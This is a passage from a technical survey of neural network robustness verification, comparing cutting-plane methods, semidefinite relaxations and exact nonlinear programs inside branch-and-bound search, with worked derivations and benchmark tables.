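Let $\lambda_j$ be the coefficient of $h_j$ once the cut's share is included. If it is positive, the neuron takes its lower line as usual, and $\gamma Q_j a_j$ contributes its smallest possible value, which is either 0 or $\gamma Q_j$. If $\lambda_j$ is negative, the integer program supplies two upper limits, $h_j \le u_j a_j$ and $h_j \le z_j - l_j(1 - a_j)$. The pass gives the second limit a weight $\pi_j$ and the first the remaining weight, $|\lambda_j| - \pi_j$. It chooses $\pi_j$ so that $a_j$ cancels:

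$$\pi_j = \frac{u_j\,|\lambda_j| - \gamma Q_j}{u_j - l_j}, \qquad \lambda_j h_j + \gamma Q_j a_j \;\ge\; -\pi_j\,(z_j - l_j).$$

With $Q_j = 0$ this is CROWN's upper line. A cut that involves $a_j$ changes the slope of that line. (If the formula puts $\pi_j$ outside the range from 0 to $|\lambda_j|$, the pass uses the nearest end and gives the leftover multiple of $a_j$ its worst value.) The result at the input is again a linear function, and the verifier tunes it as before:

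$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1,\; \gamma \ge 0} \; \min_{x \in C} \; \bigl( w(\alpha, \gamma) \cdot x + b(\alpha, \gamma) \bigr) - \gamma \cdot d.$$

With many cuts, $\gamma$ and $d$ are vectors with one entry per cut. Every allowed choice of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ gives a valid bound. The best of these bounds may fall slightly short of the linear program's optimum, because the formula for $\pi_j$ leaves out the effect on earlier layers.

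GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial solver, run with its branching turned off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU and collects new cuts at each round. Until the first cuts arrive, GCP-CROWN is the same as β-CROWN. Branch and bound works on the easiest nodes first, which leaves the hard ones until stronger cuts are available.

Zhang and colleagues tested GCP-CROWN on the same Base, Wide and Deep properties as β-CROWN, with the same time limit. The middle row for each network shows the results for an integer programming solver given α-CROWN's intervals.

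| Network | Method | Seconds | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | β-CROWN | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |
| Base | Integer program | 336 | 8,523 | 3% |
| Base | GCP-CROWN | 4.1 | 2,581 | 0% |
| Wide | β-CROWN | 78 | 116,913 | 2% |
| Wide | Integer program | 204 | 2,030 | 0% |
| Wide | GCP-CROWN | 3.0 | 2,095 | 0% |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 5.7 | 41 | 0% |
| Deep | Integer program | 77 | 1,364 | 0% |
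| Deep | GCP-CROWN | 3.9 | 111 | 0% |

This is the best evidence for cuts on small networks. With cuts, the search finished even the properties on which β-CROWN had timed out, and the slowest took a few minutes. GCP-CROWN ran on 16 processor cores and β-CROWN on one, but the extra cores alone could hardly explain an 80-fold reduction in branches.

In a harder set of 30 properties from the 2021 competition, attacks found counterexamples to three. Of the other 27, α,β-CROWN proved 11 within the 12-minute limit, GCP-CROWN proved 23, the integer program 15 and MN-BaB 10. GCP-CROWN had a smaller lead over α,β-CROWN on 72 properties of residual networks, where it proved 63 and α,β-CROWN proved 58.

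The cuts did not work as neatly as the one for property B. Zhang and colleagues examined 39 hard properties from the 2021 set, and the search used an average of 1,683 cuts for each. Before any branching, these raised the average lower bound of $-2.54$ by 0.51, about a fifth of the distance to zero, and only four properties needed no branching. The rest of the benefit came from applying the same cuts throughout the tree.

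Of the 65,647 cuts generated, all but 346 involved more than one layer, and every cut involved at least one variable $a_j$. PRIMA's constraints each stay within a single layer and include no $a_j$. Zhang and colleagues infer that single-layer constraints are generally not the best, though counting cuts does not show which cuts raised the bound.

### Cuts from finished branches

GCP-CROWN does not help when its solver, cplex, is too slow to produce cuts. On image classifiers with 5 to 30 million parameters, cplex did not finish even the first linear program in 200 seconds. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) presents BICCOS, a method in α,β-CROWN that gets cuts from the branch and bound search itself.

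When the search closes a node, it has shown that no counterexample has that combination of phases. Let $P$ be the neurons that the node fixes as active and $N$ those that it fixes as inactive. The following inequality excludes this combination and no other:

$$\sum_{j \in P} a_j - \sum_{j \in N} a_j \;\le\; |P| - 1.$$

The left-hand side can reach $|P|$ only if every neuron in $P$ is active and every neuron in $N$ is inactive. This cut holds for every counterexample that could still exist, which is enough for a proof. Unlike the cuts described so far, it need not hold for every input to the network.

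In this raw form, the cut does not help the tree that produced it. Suppose the search on property B has closed the node with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, which gives the cut $a_1 - a_2 \le 0$. In the remaining node below the first split, both neurons are active, so the cut already holds. Such a cut already holds at every open node of any tree, because each open node differs from each closed one in at least one split.

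A shorter cut excludes more, so BICCOS tries to remove splits from a closed node and checks whether the bound is still non-negative. Without the constraint on neuron 1, the node above has only $z_2 \le 0$, and its bound is still 0.5. The cut becomes $a_2 \ge 1$, which means that neuron 2 is active in any counterexample. In a larger tree, this would tighten the bound at every node that had not yet split neuron 2.

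Trying every subset of splits would take too long. BICCOS keeps each split whose multiplier is positive, since the proof relies on it. It ranks the others by how much they raised the bound when the search introduced them, drops the lower half, and recomputes the bound. It also merges cuts where it can. For example, $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ and $a_1 - a_2 \le 0$ add up to $2a_1 \le 1$, so the binary variable $a_1$ must be 0.

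Before the main search, BICCOS briefly grows several trees with different first splits and shares the cuts among them. On property B, a tree that splits neuron 1 first closes the node $z_1 \le 0$ and yields $a_1 \ge 1$. A tree that splits neuron 2 first yields $a_2 \ge 1$. With a multiplier $\gamma$ on the first of these cuts, the upper line of neuron 1 changes from $z_1/2 + 1$ to

$$\frac{2 + \gamma}{4}\,z_1 + 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2},$$

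which at $\gamma = 2$ is just $z_1$. The same happens to neuron 2, so the bound at the root becomes $2.5 - 2x_1 \ge 0.5$ and the remaining nodes are unnecessary. The main search then works outward from the root level by level, because nodes near the root have fewer splits and give shorter cuts.

Zhou and colleagues reran all three methods on the same machine. The table gives the number of properties or images verified. The upper rows cover two small, adversarially trained networks, with 200 images each, and the lower rows cover the large classifiers.

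| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (CNN-A-Adv) | 142 | 141 | 151 | 153 |
| Colour photographs (CNN-B-Adv) | 95 | 98 | 109 | 130 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

BICCOS verified the most properties in every row. On the large networks, where the solver never returned cuts, BICCOS added five or six properties, a much smaller gain than GCP-CROWN achieved on small networks. The two kinds of cut also work together. On 30 properties from the 2022 competition, β-CROWN proved 20, BICCOS without the solver's cuts 22, GCP-CROWN 25, and BICCOS with the solver's cuts 26.

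The average number of nodes fell on one photograph classifier, from 63,810 with β-CROWN to 28,559 with GCP-CROWN and 9,903 with BICCOS, but rose on another, CNN-A-Mix-4, from 1,566 to 18,271 and 10,060. Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise to the complexity of the model. A simpler explanation may be that the averages cover different images. Each average includes only the images that the method solved by branching, and on CNN-A-Mix-4 the share of images certified rose from 51.0 percent to 54.5 and 56.0 percent. The newly solved images probably had large trees, which would raise the average.

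Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the cuts were useful apart from the GPU code around them. They gave BICCOS's cuts to an integer programming solver and compared it with Venus2, a verifier that uses such a solver with its own cuts. The solver with BICCOS's cuts was faster on all four benchmarks.

### Joint constraints for a chosen few

A verifier can also save time by building joint constraints for very few neurons. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz choose two or three neurons from one layer, using a score adapted from a branching rule. Such rules are meant to identify neurons whose relaxation is too loose, and a joint constraint may tighten the relaxation enough without a split.

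For each choice of plus and minus signs on the chosen neurons, the method looks for the smallest constant that makes the inequality valid. It bounds the expression separately for each combination of phases and keeps the loosest result. For $h_1 + h_2$ in property B, the four combinations give 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the constant is 2. The groups are small because the number of sign patterns grows quickly with group size. Counting only patterns that include at least two neurons, a pair has 4, a group of three has 20, and a group of four has 72.

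Shmuel and Katz added this step to Marabou and ran it once, before the search began. They tested it on 344 robustness queries for six fully connected digit networks, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Marabou solved 301 queries with the new step and 202 without it. The average time per solved query fell from 751 to 619 seconds, even though the larger set presumably included harder queries. When they built constraints for nearly all unstable neurons, Marabou solved only 94 queries.

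One network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries solved, and on another the new step solved no more than before. More constraints were occasionally better. On a network with products of neurons and a softmax layer, the full version solved all 36 queries, the partial version 29 and plain Marabou 10. The experiments ran on two processor cores and did not include PRIMA or β-CROWN, so they show that a few joint constraints help Marabou, but not that such constraints would help a verifier that already bounds thousands of nodes at once.

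### What the constraints cost

Time spent on cuts is wasted when a problem is easy to solve without them. On most of their networks, Shmuel and Katz found dozens of easier queries that plain Marabou solved faster. BICCOS spends 2 to 10 seconds growing its extra trees and another 3 to 20 seconds shortening cuts on hard problems, while β-CROWN solves most properties of small networks within 10 seconds. GCP-CROWN avoids part of this delay by running the solver in parallel, but starting it and collecting the cuts still takes a few seconds.

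Zhou and colleagues reply that a verifier should be judged by how many problems it solves within the time limit, so a few extra seconds are worthwhile if it solves more. This holds for competitions, where limits run to minutes. It is less convincing for someone who has to check thousands of easy properties, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the cuts may not have time to help when the limit is short. Adding cuts does not guarantee more proofs either. In their runs on the digit classifier, GCP-CROWN took twice as long as β-CROWN on average and certified one fewer image.

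Cuts add fairly little memory. Each cut needs a row of coefficients, but all nodes can share the same rows because BICCOS handles later splits without rewriting the cuts. Each node has its own multiplier for each cut, so 1,683 cuts and a batch of 1,024 nodes require about 1.7 million multipliers, or 7 megabytes. MN-BaB needs more memory because it also tunes parameters for the intermediate bounds, and it reduces this by sharing those parameters among the neurons of a layer.

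Even with both kinds of cut available, BICCOS failed to decide 43 of the 168 CIFAR-100 properties that might hold. On CNN-B-Adv, it found neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample for about one image in ten.

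## The case for semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation adds many constraints on groups of neurons at once, where a cutting plane adds one. It can do this because it includes the products of pairs of neuron values, which linear bounds leave out. Its proponents argue that this makes the bound tight enough to settle many properties at the root, before any branching. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the version that most later work starts from.

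### ReLU as a quadratic equation

The starting point is an exact description of a ReLU without a maximum:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h\,(h - z) = 0.$$

The equation allows only $h = 0$ and $h = z$, and the inequalities require $h$ to be the larger of the two. We can also write the range of an input with a square, since $x_j$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ exactly when $x_j^2 \le 1$.

The verifier then gives every product its own variable. It lists the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs in a vector $v$ and forms the matrix $P = vv^\top$, whose entries are all these values and their pairwise products. Each condition above is linear in these entries. The only nonconvex requirement left is that $P$ have the form $vv^\top$, and therefore rank 1. The relaxation replaces it with the weaker requirement that $P$ be positive semidefinite, which means that for any weighted sum of the entries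 of $v$, the square computed from the entries of $P$ must not be negative.

Property B shows how much information survives. The ReLU equation implies $(2h - z)^2 = z^2$, so define $w_i = 2h_i - z_i$. Then

$$h_1 + h_2 = x_1 + \tfrac12 (w_1 + w_2), \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 \le 4.$$

Since $(w_1 - w_2)^2$ is not negative, $(w_1 + w_2)^2$ is at most $2 \times 4 = 8$. Therefore $h_1 + h_2 \le 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, and $f_B \ge 0.086$. Every step uses only linear relations between products and the fact that squares are non-negative, so the semidefinite program can reproduce it, and 2.41 is the tightest bound it can give. The triangle relaxation gave 3, and the true maximum is 2. The lower bound on $f_B$ is positive, which proves property B without a split. The semidefinite relaxation also proves property A, because $f_A = \tfrac12(w_1 + w_2)$ and neither $w_i$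 can be negative.

The improvement comes from $z_1^2 + z_2^2 \le 4$. The two intervals $[-2, 2]$ only imply that this sum is at most 8.

For a single neuron, the triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. On the interval $[-1, 3]$, the semidefinite relaxation allows $h$ up to 0.87 at $z = 0$, while the triangle allows at most 0.75. Later semidefinite verifiers add the triangle's upper line as a constraint. With many neurons, the semidefinite relaxation is tighter. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer of $m$ neurons with $d$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$ and random weights of $\pm 1$, and bound the sum of the outputs from above. The linear program gives a bound of at least $md/2$, while the semidefinite program gives, with high probability, at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. If $m = d$, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound grows like $\sqrt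 d$.

They then tested three digit classifiers on 1,000 images at radius 0.1. The table shows the percentage of images that each method failed to certify and the percentage on which an attack succeeded.

| Hidden neurons | Training | Attack | Semidefinite | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Penalty on the gradient | 15 | 20 | 97 |
| 500 | Loss from a linear relaxation | 18 | 20 | 22 |
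| 350, in three layers | Adversarial | 9 | 18 | 100 |

In the last row, both programs took their intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, and an LP with tighter intervals would have done less badly. Loose intervals don't explain the LP's poor result in the first row, because the intervals of a single hidden layer are exact.

### What the matrix costs

The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. For the three-layer classifier, $v$ has 1,135 entries (784 pixels, 350 neurons and the number 1), so $P$ has about 645,000 distinct entries.

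The standard solvers use interior-point methods. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, give the time for one iteration as

$$O(n^3 m + n^2 m^2 + m^3),$$

where $n$ is the side of the matrix and $m$ the number of constraints, and the memory as $O(n^2 + m^2)$. People often describe this cost as cubic, which is right if $m$ stays fixed. But each neuron brings its own constraints, so $m$ grows with $n$ and doubling the network multiplies the time per iteration by about 16. For a classifier with 65,000 neurons, just storing $P$ in double precision would take 34 gigabytes.

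One remedy uses the fact that each layer depends only on the one before. Batten and colleagues replaced the single large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of neighbouring layers and required the matrices to agree where they overlap. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) added linear cuts to this layered form step by step and raised the certified share from 0 to 82 percent on digit networks with about 10,000 neurons.

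### An early attempt inside a search tree

In 2023 Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio put the layered relaxation inside branch and bound. Their search branches on equations of the form $s = t^2$, where $t$ is a weighted sum of neuron values, instead of on ReLU phases. The relaxation allows every point between the parabola and the chord joining its ends, and the search halves the interval of $t$ where the error is largest. Each halving reduces the total area of that region to a quarter.

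The evaluation used the first 100 test images for each network. The three networks at the top of the table are the 2018 classifiers.

| Hidden layers | Semidefinite, no search | Semidefinite, with search | Seconds | β-CROWN | Seconds | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100 and 50 | 91% | 92% | 2,161 | 88% | 8 | 94% |
| 1 of 500 (linear loss) | 80% | 80% | 284 | 80% | 0.1 | 80% |
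| 1 of 500 (gradient penalty) | 84% | 84% | 6,800 | 76% | 65 | 84% |
| 5 of 100 | 75% | 80% | 1,379 | 78% | 238 | 91% |
| 8 of 100 | 35% | 47% | 625 | 69% | 461 | 86% |
| 5 of 200 | 92% | 93% | 3,875 | 84% | 190 | 96% |

Lan and colleagues give no node counts, but the trees were probably tiny. Images took 2 to 40 percent longer on average with the search than without it, and a single split requires solving two more semidefinite programs, so most images probably needed no split.

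These results support using semidefinite relaxations on shallow networks. On one of the 500-neuron classifiers, the relaxation reached the attack limit, while β-CROWN was eight points below it. On the deepest network, β-CROWN was 22 points ahead. Depth seems to be the problem, since Lan and colleagues cite a proof that the relaxation can be exact for one hidden layer but becomes loose for several. The running times are harder to compare because β-CROWN used a GPU and the semidefinite solver did not.

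### One extra number per layer

*SDP-CROWN* avoids the matrix variable of a semidefinite relaxation. CROWN bounds a layer by a linear function of its pre-activations, with slopes and a constant. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and uses the dual of a semidefinite program to find a better constant.

To see how, let the inputs of property B fill the disc $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$ instead of the square. Then $z_1^2 + z_2^2 \le 2$, and each $z_i$ lies in $[-\sqrt2, \sqrt2]$. A ReLU is exactly $h_i = z_i/2 + |z_i|/2$. CROWN's upper line replaces each $|z_i|/2$ with its largest value, $\sqrt2/2$, so $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + \sqrt2$ and $f_B \ge 0.086$. But $|z_1|$ and $|z_2|$ can't both be at their largest on a disc. For any $\lambda > 0$,

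$$\frac{|z_i|}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda z_i^2}{2} + \frac{1}{8\lambda},$$

because the right side minus the left is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\bigl(|z_i| - \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\bigr)^2$. Adding the two neurons and using the disc gives

$$\frac{|z_1| + |z_2|}{2} \;\le\; \lambda + \frac{1}{4\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the right-hand side is 1, so $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1$ and $f_B \ge 0.5$, the exact minimum. At $\lambda = 1$ the right-hand side is 1.25, which is looser but still valid, and tighter than CROWN's $\sqrt2$.

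This $\lambda$ is the extra parameter, and each layer has one. It penalizes leaving the ball, much as β penalizes violating a split constraint, and the verifier tunes it together with the slopes by gradient ascent. The backward pass is otherwise unchanged.

For a ball of radius $\rho$ centred at zero, the best $\lambda$ changes the constant from

$$-\rho \sum_i |g_i| \qquad \text{to} \qquad -\rho \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2},$$

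where the $g_i$ are the slopes of the neurons that take their upper lines. With $n$ such neurons, the sum is at most $\sqrt n$ times the root, and it is exactly that when all the slopes are equal. This is where the factor of $\sqrt n$ comes from. The proof covers a single ReLU layer and a centred ball; for anything deeper the evidence is experimental.

The gain from a semidefinite relaxation depends on the shape of the input region. A ball excludes inputs with every coordinate at its limit, which a box allows. A ball that encloses an $n$-dimensional box must reach the corners, so its radius is $\sqrt n$ times the half-width of the box, and this larger radius can cancel the whole gain.

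The experiments therefore use Euclidean balls. The table gives the share of 200 images certified on four of the nine networks, with times in seconds in brackets. Branch and bound had 300 seconds per image. The Lipschitz method only multiplies together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. Times are averages per image, except for the Lipschitz method, where they are the total time to compute that product.

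| Network | Neurons | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 994 | 1.5% (1.2) | 36% (302) | 29% (0.02) | 32.5% (2.5) | 54% |
| Digits, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0% (17) | 16% (257) | 77.5% (0.1) | 81.5% (12) | 84.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-B | 15,876 | 0% (8.7) | 3% (193) | 33% (0.3) | 49.5% (16) | 59.5% |
| Photographs, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 2.5% (47) | 5% (289) | 47.5% (1.2) | 63.5% (73) | 72.5% |

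Splitting hardly helped on the larger networks, presumably because too many neurons were unstable. But the comparison favors SDP-CROWN, because the experimenters had retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant. On three of the four, even the Lipschitz product beat β-CROWN. Using one number per layer also makes SDP-CROWN looser than a full semidefinite relaxation, which certified 53 percent on the first row's network, one point below the attack limit, in about 18 minutes per image.

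### Networks without the special training

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that SDP-CROWN did much worse on networks without that retraining. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. The enclosing ellipsoid can be far too wide in the directions where the true shape is narrow.

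Their new version keeps the tilted shape. An exact treatment would again require a large semidefinite condition, namely that $\sigma I - M$ be positive semidefinite for a matrix $M$ built from the weights and multipliers. They replace it with a stricter test that is easy to check, which in its simplest form is

$$\sigma \;\ge\; M_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} |M_{ij}| \qquad \text{for every row } i.$$

In a convolutional layer most entries of $M$ are zero, so a GPU can compute the sums quickly. The new version also tunes the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

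It also works inside β-CROWN's search tree. Each ReLU split adds a β as usual, and each subproblem starts from its parent's multipliers. The multipliers for the tilted shape keep their root values, so the verifier computes the slowest term only once. The table shows the share of images certified, again for Euclidean balls, with 150 seconds per image for the methods that search.

| Network | β-CROWN | Original SDP-CROWN | New bound, no search | New bound, with search | Attack limit |
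|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| Digits, adversarial | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv4 | 12.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

On CNN-A-Adv, the original SDP-CROWN certified fewer images than β-CROWN. Without any splitting, the new bound certified three times as many as β-CROWN and took 25 seconds per image, compared with β-CROWN's 122. This is the best evidence so far that a semidefinite bound can be fast enough to use at the nodes of a search tree. Splitting added another 4.5 to 17.5 percentage points to the share of images certified, which is evidence for keeping the tree. Chiu and colleagues also give a version for other input shapes, including boxes, but these results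 don't test that version.

### Products that cannot be negative

The opposite approach is to tighten the relaxation further and look for a faster way to solve it. Each ReLU can be written with two non-negative numbers, $h$ and $h - z$. The product of any two such numbers is also non-negative, even if they come from different neurons. The ordinary semidefinite relaxation doesn't enforce this. In its best solution for property B, the matrix entry for $(h_1 - z_1)(h_2 - z_2)$ is $-0.21$, which no input can produce. Requiring the entries for all such products to be non-negative excludes that solution and tightens the bound.

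In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) study this doubly non-negative relaxation, the first step in a hierarchy that approximates an exact but intractable formulation by Brown and colleagues. Brown's group found that leaving out the non-negativity conditions caused relative errors of 100 to 10,000.

The new conditions make the matrix program take even more computation to solve, so Zhang and colleagues write the matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has two columns. For $n = 1{,}000$, this reduces the number of unknowns from about 500,000 to 2,000. $YY^\top$ is always positive semidefinite, but the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum.

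A local minimum proves nothing here. Suppose the relaxation's true minimum is $-0.3$, the network's is $-0.1$, and the solver stops at $0.2$. Reporting 0.2 as a lower bound would certify a false property. (When a nonlinear program searches for counterexamples, a local solution does no such harm, because any allowed input with a negative margin is a counterexample.)

To turn the local solution into a bound, the verifier has to show that it is the global minimum of the relaxation. It combines the objective with the constraints, each weighted by a multiplier, into a certificate matrix $S$. If $S$ is positive semidefinite, no point that the relaxation allows has a lower value. For the ordinary semidefinite relaxation, the multipliers are usually unique and the check is easy. Here, however, so many non-negativity conditions are active at once that the multipliers are not unique, and the solver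 may return a set that fails the check even when the solution is optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore search over all valid multipliers for the set that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. If that eigenvalue is at least zero, $S$ is positive semidefinite and the bound is proved.

This search is a semidefinite program of the same size as the one the factorisation was meant to avoid. They note that the search can stop at the first multipliers that work, and leave a scalable version to future work.

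The main test used 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, and compared the results with exact solutions from a mixed-integer program. The factorised method matched the exact answer in 95 percent of cases. Across wider and deeper variants, it found and certified the relaxation's global minimum in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the architecture, and it never certified a wrong minimum. The relaxation was exact in all but two cases, so nearly all the failures occurred because the method stopped at a local minimum.

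### Does a tight relaxation make branching unnecessary?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a tight relaxation needs no branching. This is true by definition, and the relaxation was nearly always tight on their networks. But ten ReLUs divide a two-dimensional input into at most 56 regions, which any complete verifier can check quickly. In a separate timing test on artificial networks with a single allowed input, the interior-point solver ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The factorised program continued to run, but an interior-point search for its certificate would involve a matrix of the same size. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it is not known whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

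The claim has some support for networks of around 1,000 neurons. On several shallow classifiers, full or layered semidefinite relaxations brought verified accuracy within a few percentage points of the upper bound set by attacks, and they certified images that β-CROWN could not resolve within its time limit. They took from about 5 minutes to nearly 2 hours per image, and they fell well behind with eight hidden layers.

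Nobody has solved the full relaxation for networks with more than 10,000 neurons using a practical amount of compute. The methods that handle networks of that size replace the matrix with something much simpler, which loosens the bound again. On ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN's verified accuracy was nine percentage points below the upper bound established by attacks.

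## The case for an exact nonlinear program at the nodes

The methods described so far all relax the network and aim to keep the relaxation tight. E-Globe, which Li, Kazi and colleagues posted as a preprint in February 2026, instead encodes the network exactly at selected nodes of the search tree, but gives up the guarantee of finding the global minimum. A nonlinear solver finds a local minimum of the exact problem. Because that minimum is the margin of an actual input, it is an upper bound on $f^\star$. The lower bounds still come from β-CROWN. Li and colleagues argue that narrowing the gap from both sides locates $f^\star$ without visiting every subproblem.

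### ReLU without a kink

Gradient-based solvers have trouble with ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) gave a trained ReLU network directly to the interior-point solver Ipopt. It was still oscillating between similar values after 3,000 iterations, but converged in 25 with a smooth activation in place of ReLU.

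Complementarity constraints remove the kink by writing each unstable neuron with two non-negative numbers:

$$z = p - q, \qquad h = p, \qquad p \ge 0, \quad q \ge 0, \quad pq = 0.$$

For example, $z = 3$ gives $p = 3$ and $q = 0$, while $z = -2$ gives $p = 0$ and $q = 2$. The product condition is needed because without it $z = 3$ could also be $5 - 2$, with an output of 5. Since $q = h - z$, the condition is the same quadratic equation that semidefinite relaxations start from, but E-Globe keeps it exact, which makes the problem nonconvex. Unlike the integer program, this problem has no variables restricted to 0 or 1.

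For property B, the solver's problem is to minimise $2.5 - p_1 - p_2$ over the input square, subject to

$$x_1 + x_2 = p_1 - q_1, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = p_2 - q_2, \qquad p_1 q_1 = p_2 q_2 = 0,$$

with all four new variables non-negative.

In practice the solver needs some tolerance, so Li and colleagues recommend replacing $pq = 0$ with $pq \le \delta$ for a $\delta$ between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$. They put the effect on the upper bound below $10^{-5}$, but it can be larger. At $z = 0$ the relaxed condition allows $p = q = \sqrt{\delta}$, which is about 0.003 when $\delta = 10^{-5}$. At the corner $(1, 1)$ of property B, the solver could therefore return 0.497 when the network's margin is 0.5, which would put its upper bound below the true minimum. Running the returned input through the actual network and using the resulting value as the bound fixes this and takes almost no time.

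### How good local minima tend to be

Yang and colleagues wanted to optimise engines and oil wells using neural networks in place of slow simulations, and they state that their complementarity formulation guarantees only local optima. One of their tests is close to verification. For each of 100 handwritten digits, they searched for the nearest image that the network would classify as a zero, with a limit of one hour per digit. The table compares the integer program, solved with CPLEX, with the complementarity version, solved with Ipopt. Distances and times are averages.

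| Hidden neurons | Integer program: distance | Seconds | Proved optimal | Complementarity: distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.79 | 1.8 | 100 | 1.80 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 1.75 | 77 | 100 | 1.77 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.16 | 3,078 | 16 | 2.18 | 23 |
| 100 and 100 | 54.83 | 3,600 | 0 | 1.78 | 57 |

On the two smallest networks, where the integer program found every true minimum, the local solutions were about 1 percent worse on average. On the largest network, the integer program ran out of time with poor solutions, and the local solver found far better ones. On the engine problem, however, some local minima were up to 10 percent worse than the best known solution.

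*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same encoding to verification. It seeks the largest ball around an input that contains no counterexample, whose radius is the distance to the nearest counterexample. It first runs Ipopt and uses the solution to sort the neurons. Neurons with $p > 0$ are treated as active, those with $q > 0$ as inactive, and those with both at zero as undecided. It then solves an integer program with binary variables for the undecided neurons only. On a network with 894 neurons, counting inputs, this took 1.34 seconds for digits and 5.96 for colour photographs, compared with 10.48 and 17.47 for the full integer program. The optimality gaps were 0.004 and 0.0009.

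The reduced integer program finds the nearest counterexample only among phase patterns that agree with Ipopt's answer on the decided neurons. If another pattern has even a slightly nearer one, the radius is too large and the supposedly safe ball contains a counterexample. Chehade and colleagues therefore claim global optimality only where the phases stay the same. E-Globe, which shares several authors with LEVIS, drops the reduced integer program and gets the missing lower bound from β-CROWN.

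### How E-Globe searches

1. Run α-CROWN at the root to get intermediate bounds and a lower bound on $f^\star$. If the lower bound is positive, report that the property holds.
2. Solve the nonlinear program at the root. If the result is negative, report the input as a counterexample.
3. Take the node with the smallest lower bound, split an unstable neuron, and bound both children with β-CROWN.
4. After a set number of β-CROWN bounds, solve the nonlinear program in a child as well.
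5. Stop when the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a chosen $\epsilon$, when they settle the sign, or when the search reaches its iteration limit.

Li and colleagues recommend setting the interval in step 4 so that the β-CROWN bounds between two nonlinear solves take about as long as one solve, which gives each method roughly half the time. Their solver took 1.36 seconds on digit problems at radius 0.1, while β-CROWN averaged 0.44 milliseconds per branch on the Base network, so one solve takes as long as about 3,000 branches. The networks and machines differ, so this is only a rough guide. In a full binary tree, halving the search time reduces the depth reached by only one level.

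Warm starts make the repeated solves faster. A split fixes the phase of one neuron, so the child's problem is nearly the same as the parent's. The neuron's product condition is replaced by $q = 0$ if the neuron is active and by $p = 0$ if it is inactive. Ipopt solves a large linear system at each iteration, and the split changes that system by a matrix of rank at most 4. Starting from the parent's solution and multipliers, Ipopt usually needs only a few iterations. Li and colleagues measured a speedup of 2 to 5 times on one representative problem over the first five rounds of branching.

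The solution also guides the choice of splits. Each nonlinear solve gives a phase pattern, active or inactive, for the unstable neurons. E-Globe takes the ordinary score from filtered smart branching and adds a bonus for agreement with that pattern:

$$\text{score} = s + \lambda\,\frac{n_m}{n_u},$$

where $s$ is the ordinary score of a subproblem, $n_u$ the number of unstable neurons, and $n_m$ the number whose phase in that subproblem matches the pattern. The purpose is to reach the region with the worst inputs early, since the lower bound has to rise there before the gap can close.

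### The measurements

The main comparison covers ten digit images and a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table gives the average distance of each bound from the true minimum, which an exact or high-precision solver provided.

| Method | Kind of bound | Distance, radius 0.1 | Seconds | Distance, radius 0.01 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN with interval intermediate bounds | lower | 68.01 | 0.003 | 2.57 | 0.001 |
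| CROWN | lower | 42.73 | 0.002 | 0.472 | 0.001 |
| α-CROWN | lower | 35.53 | 0.11 | 0.467 | 0.10 |
| Nonlinear program | upper | 0.43 | 1.36 | 0.0004 | 0.38 |

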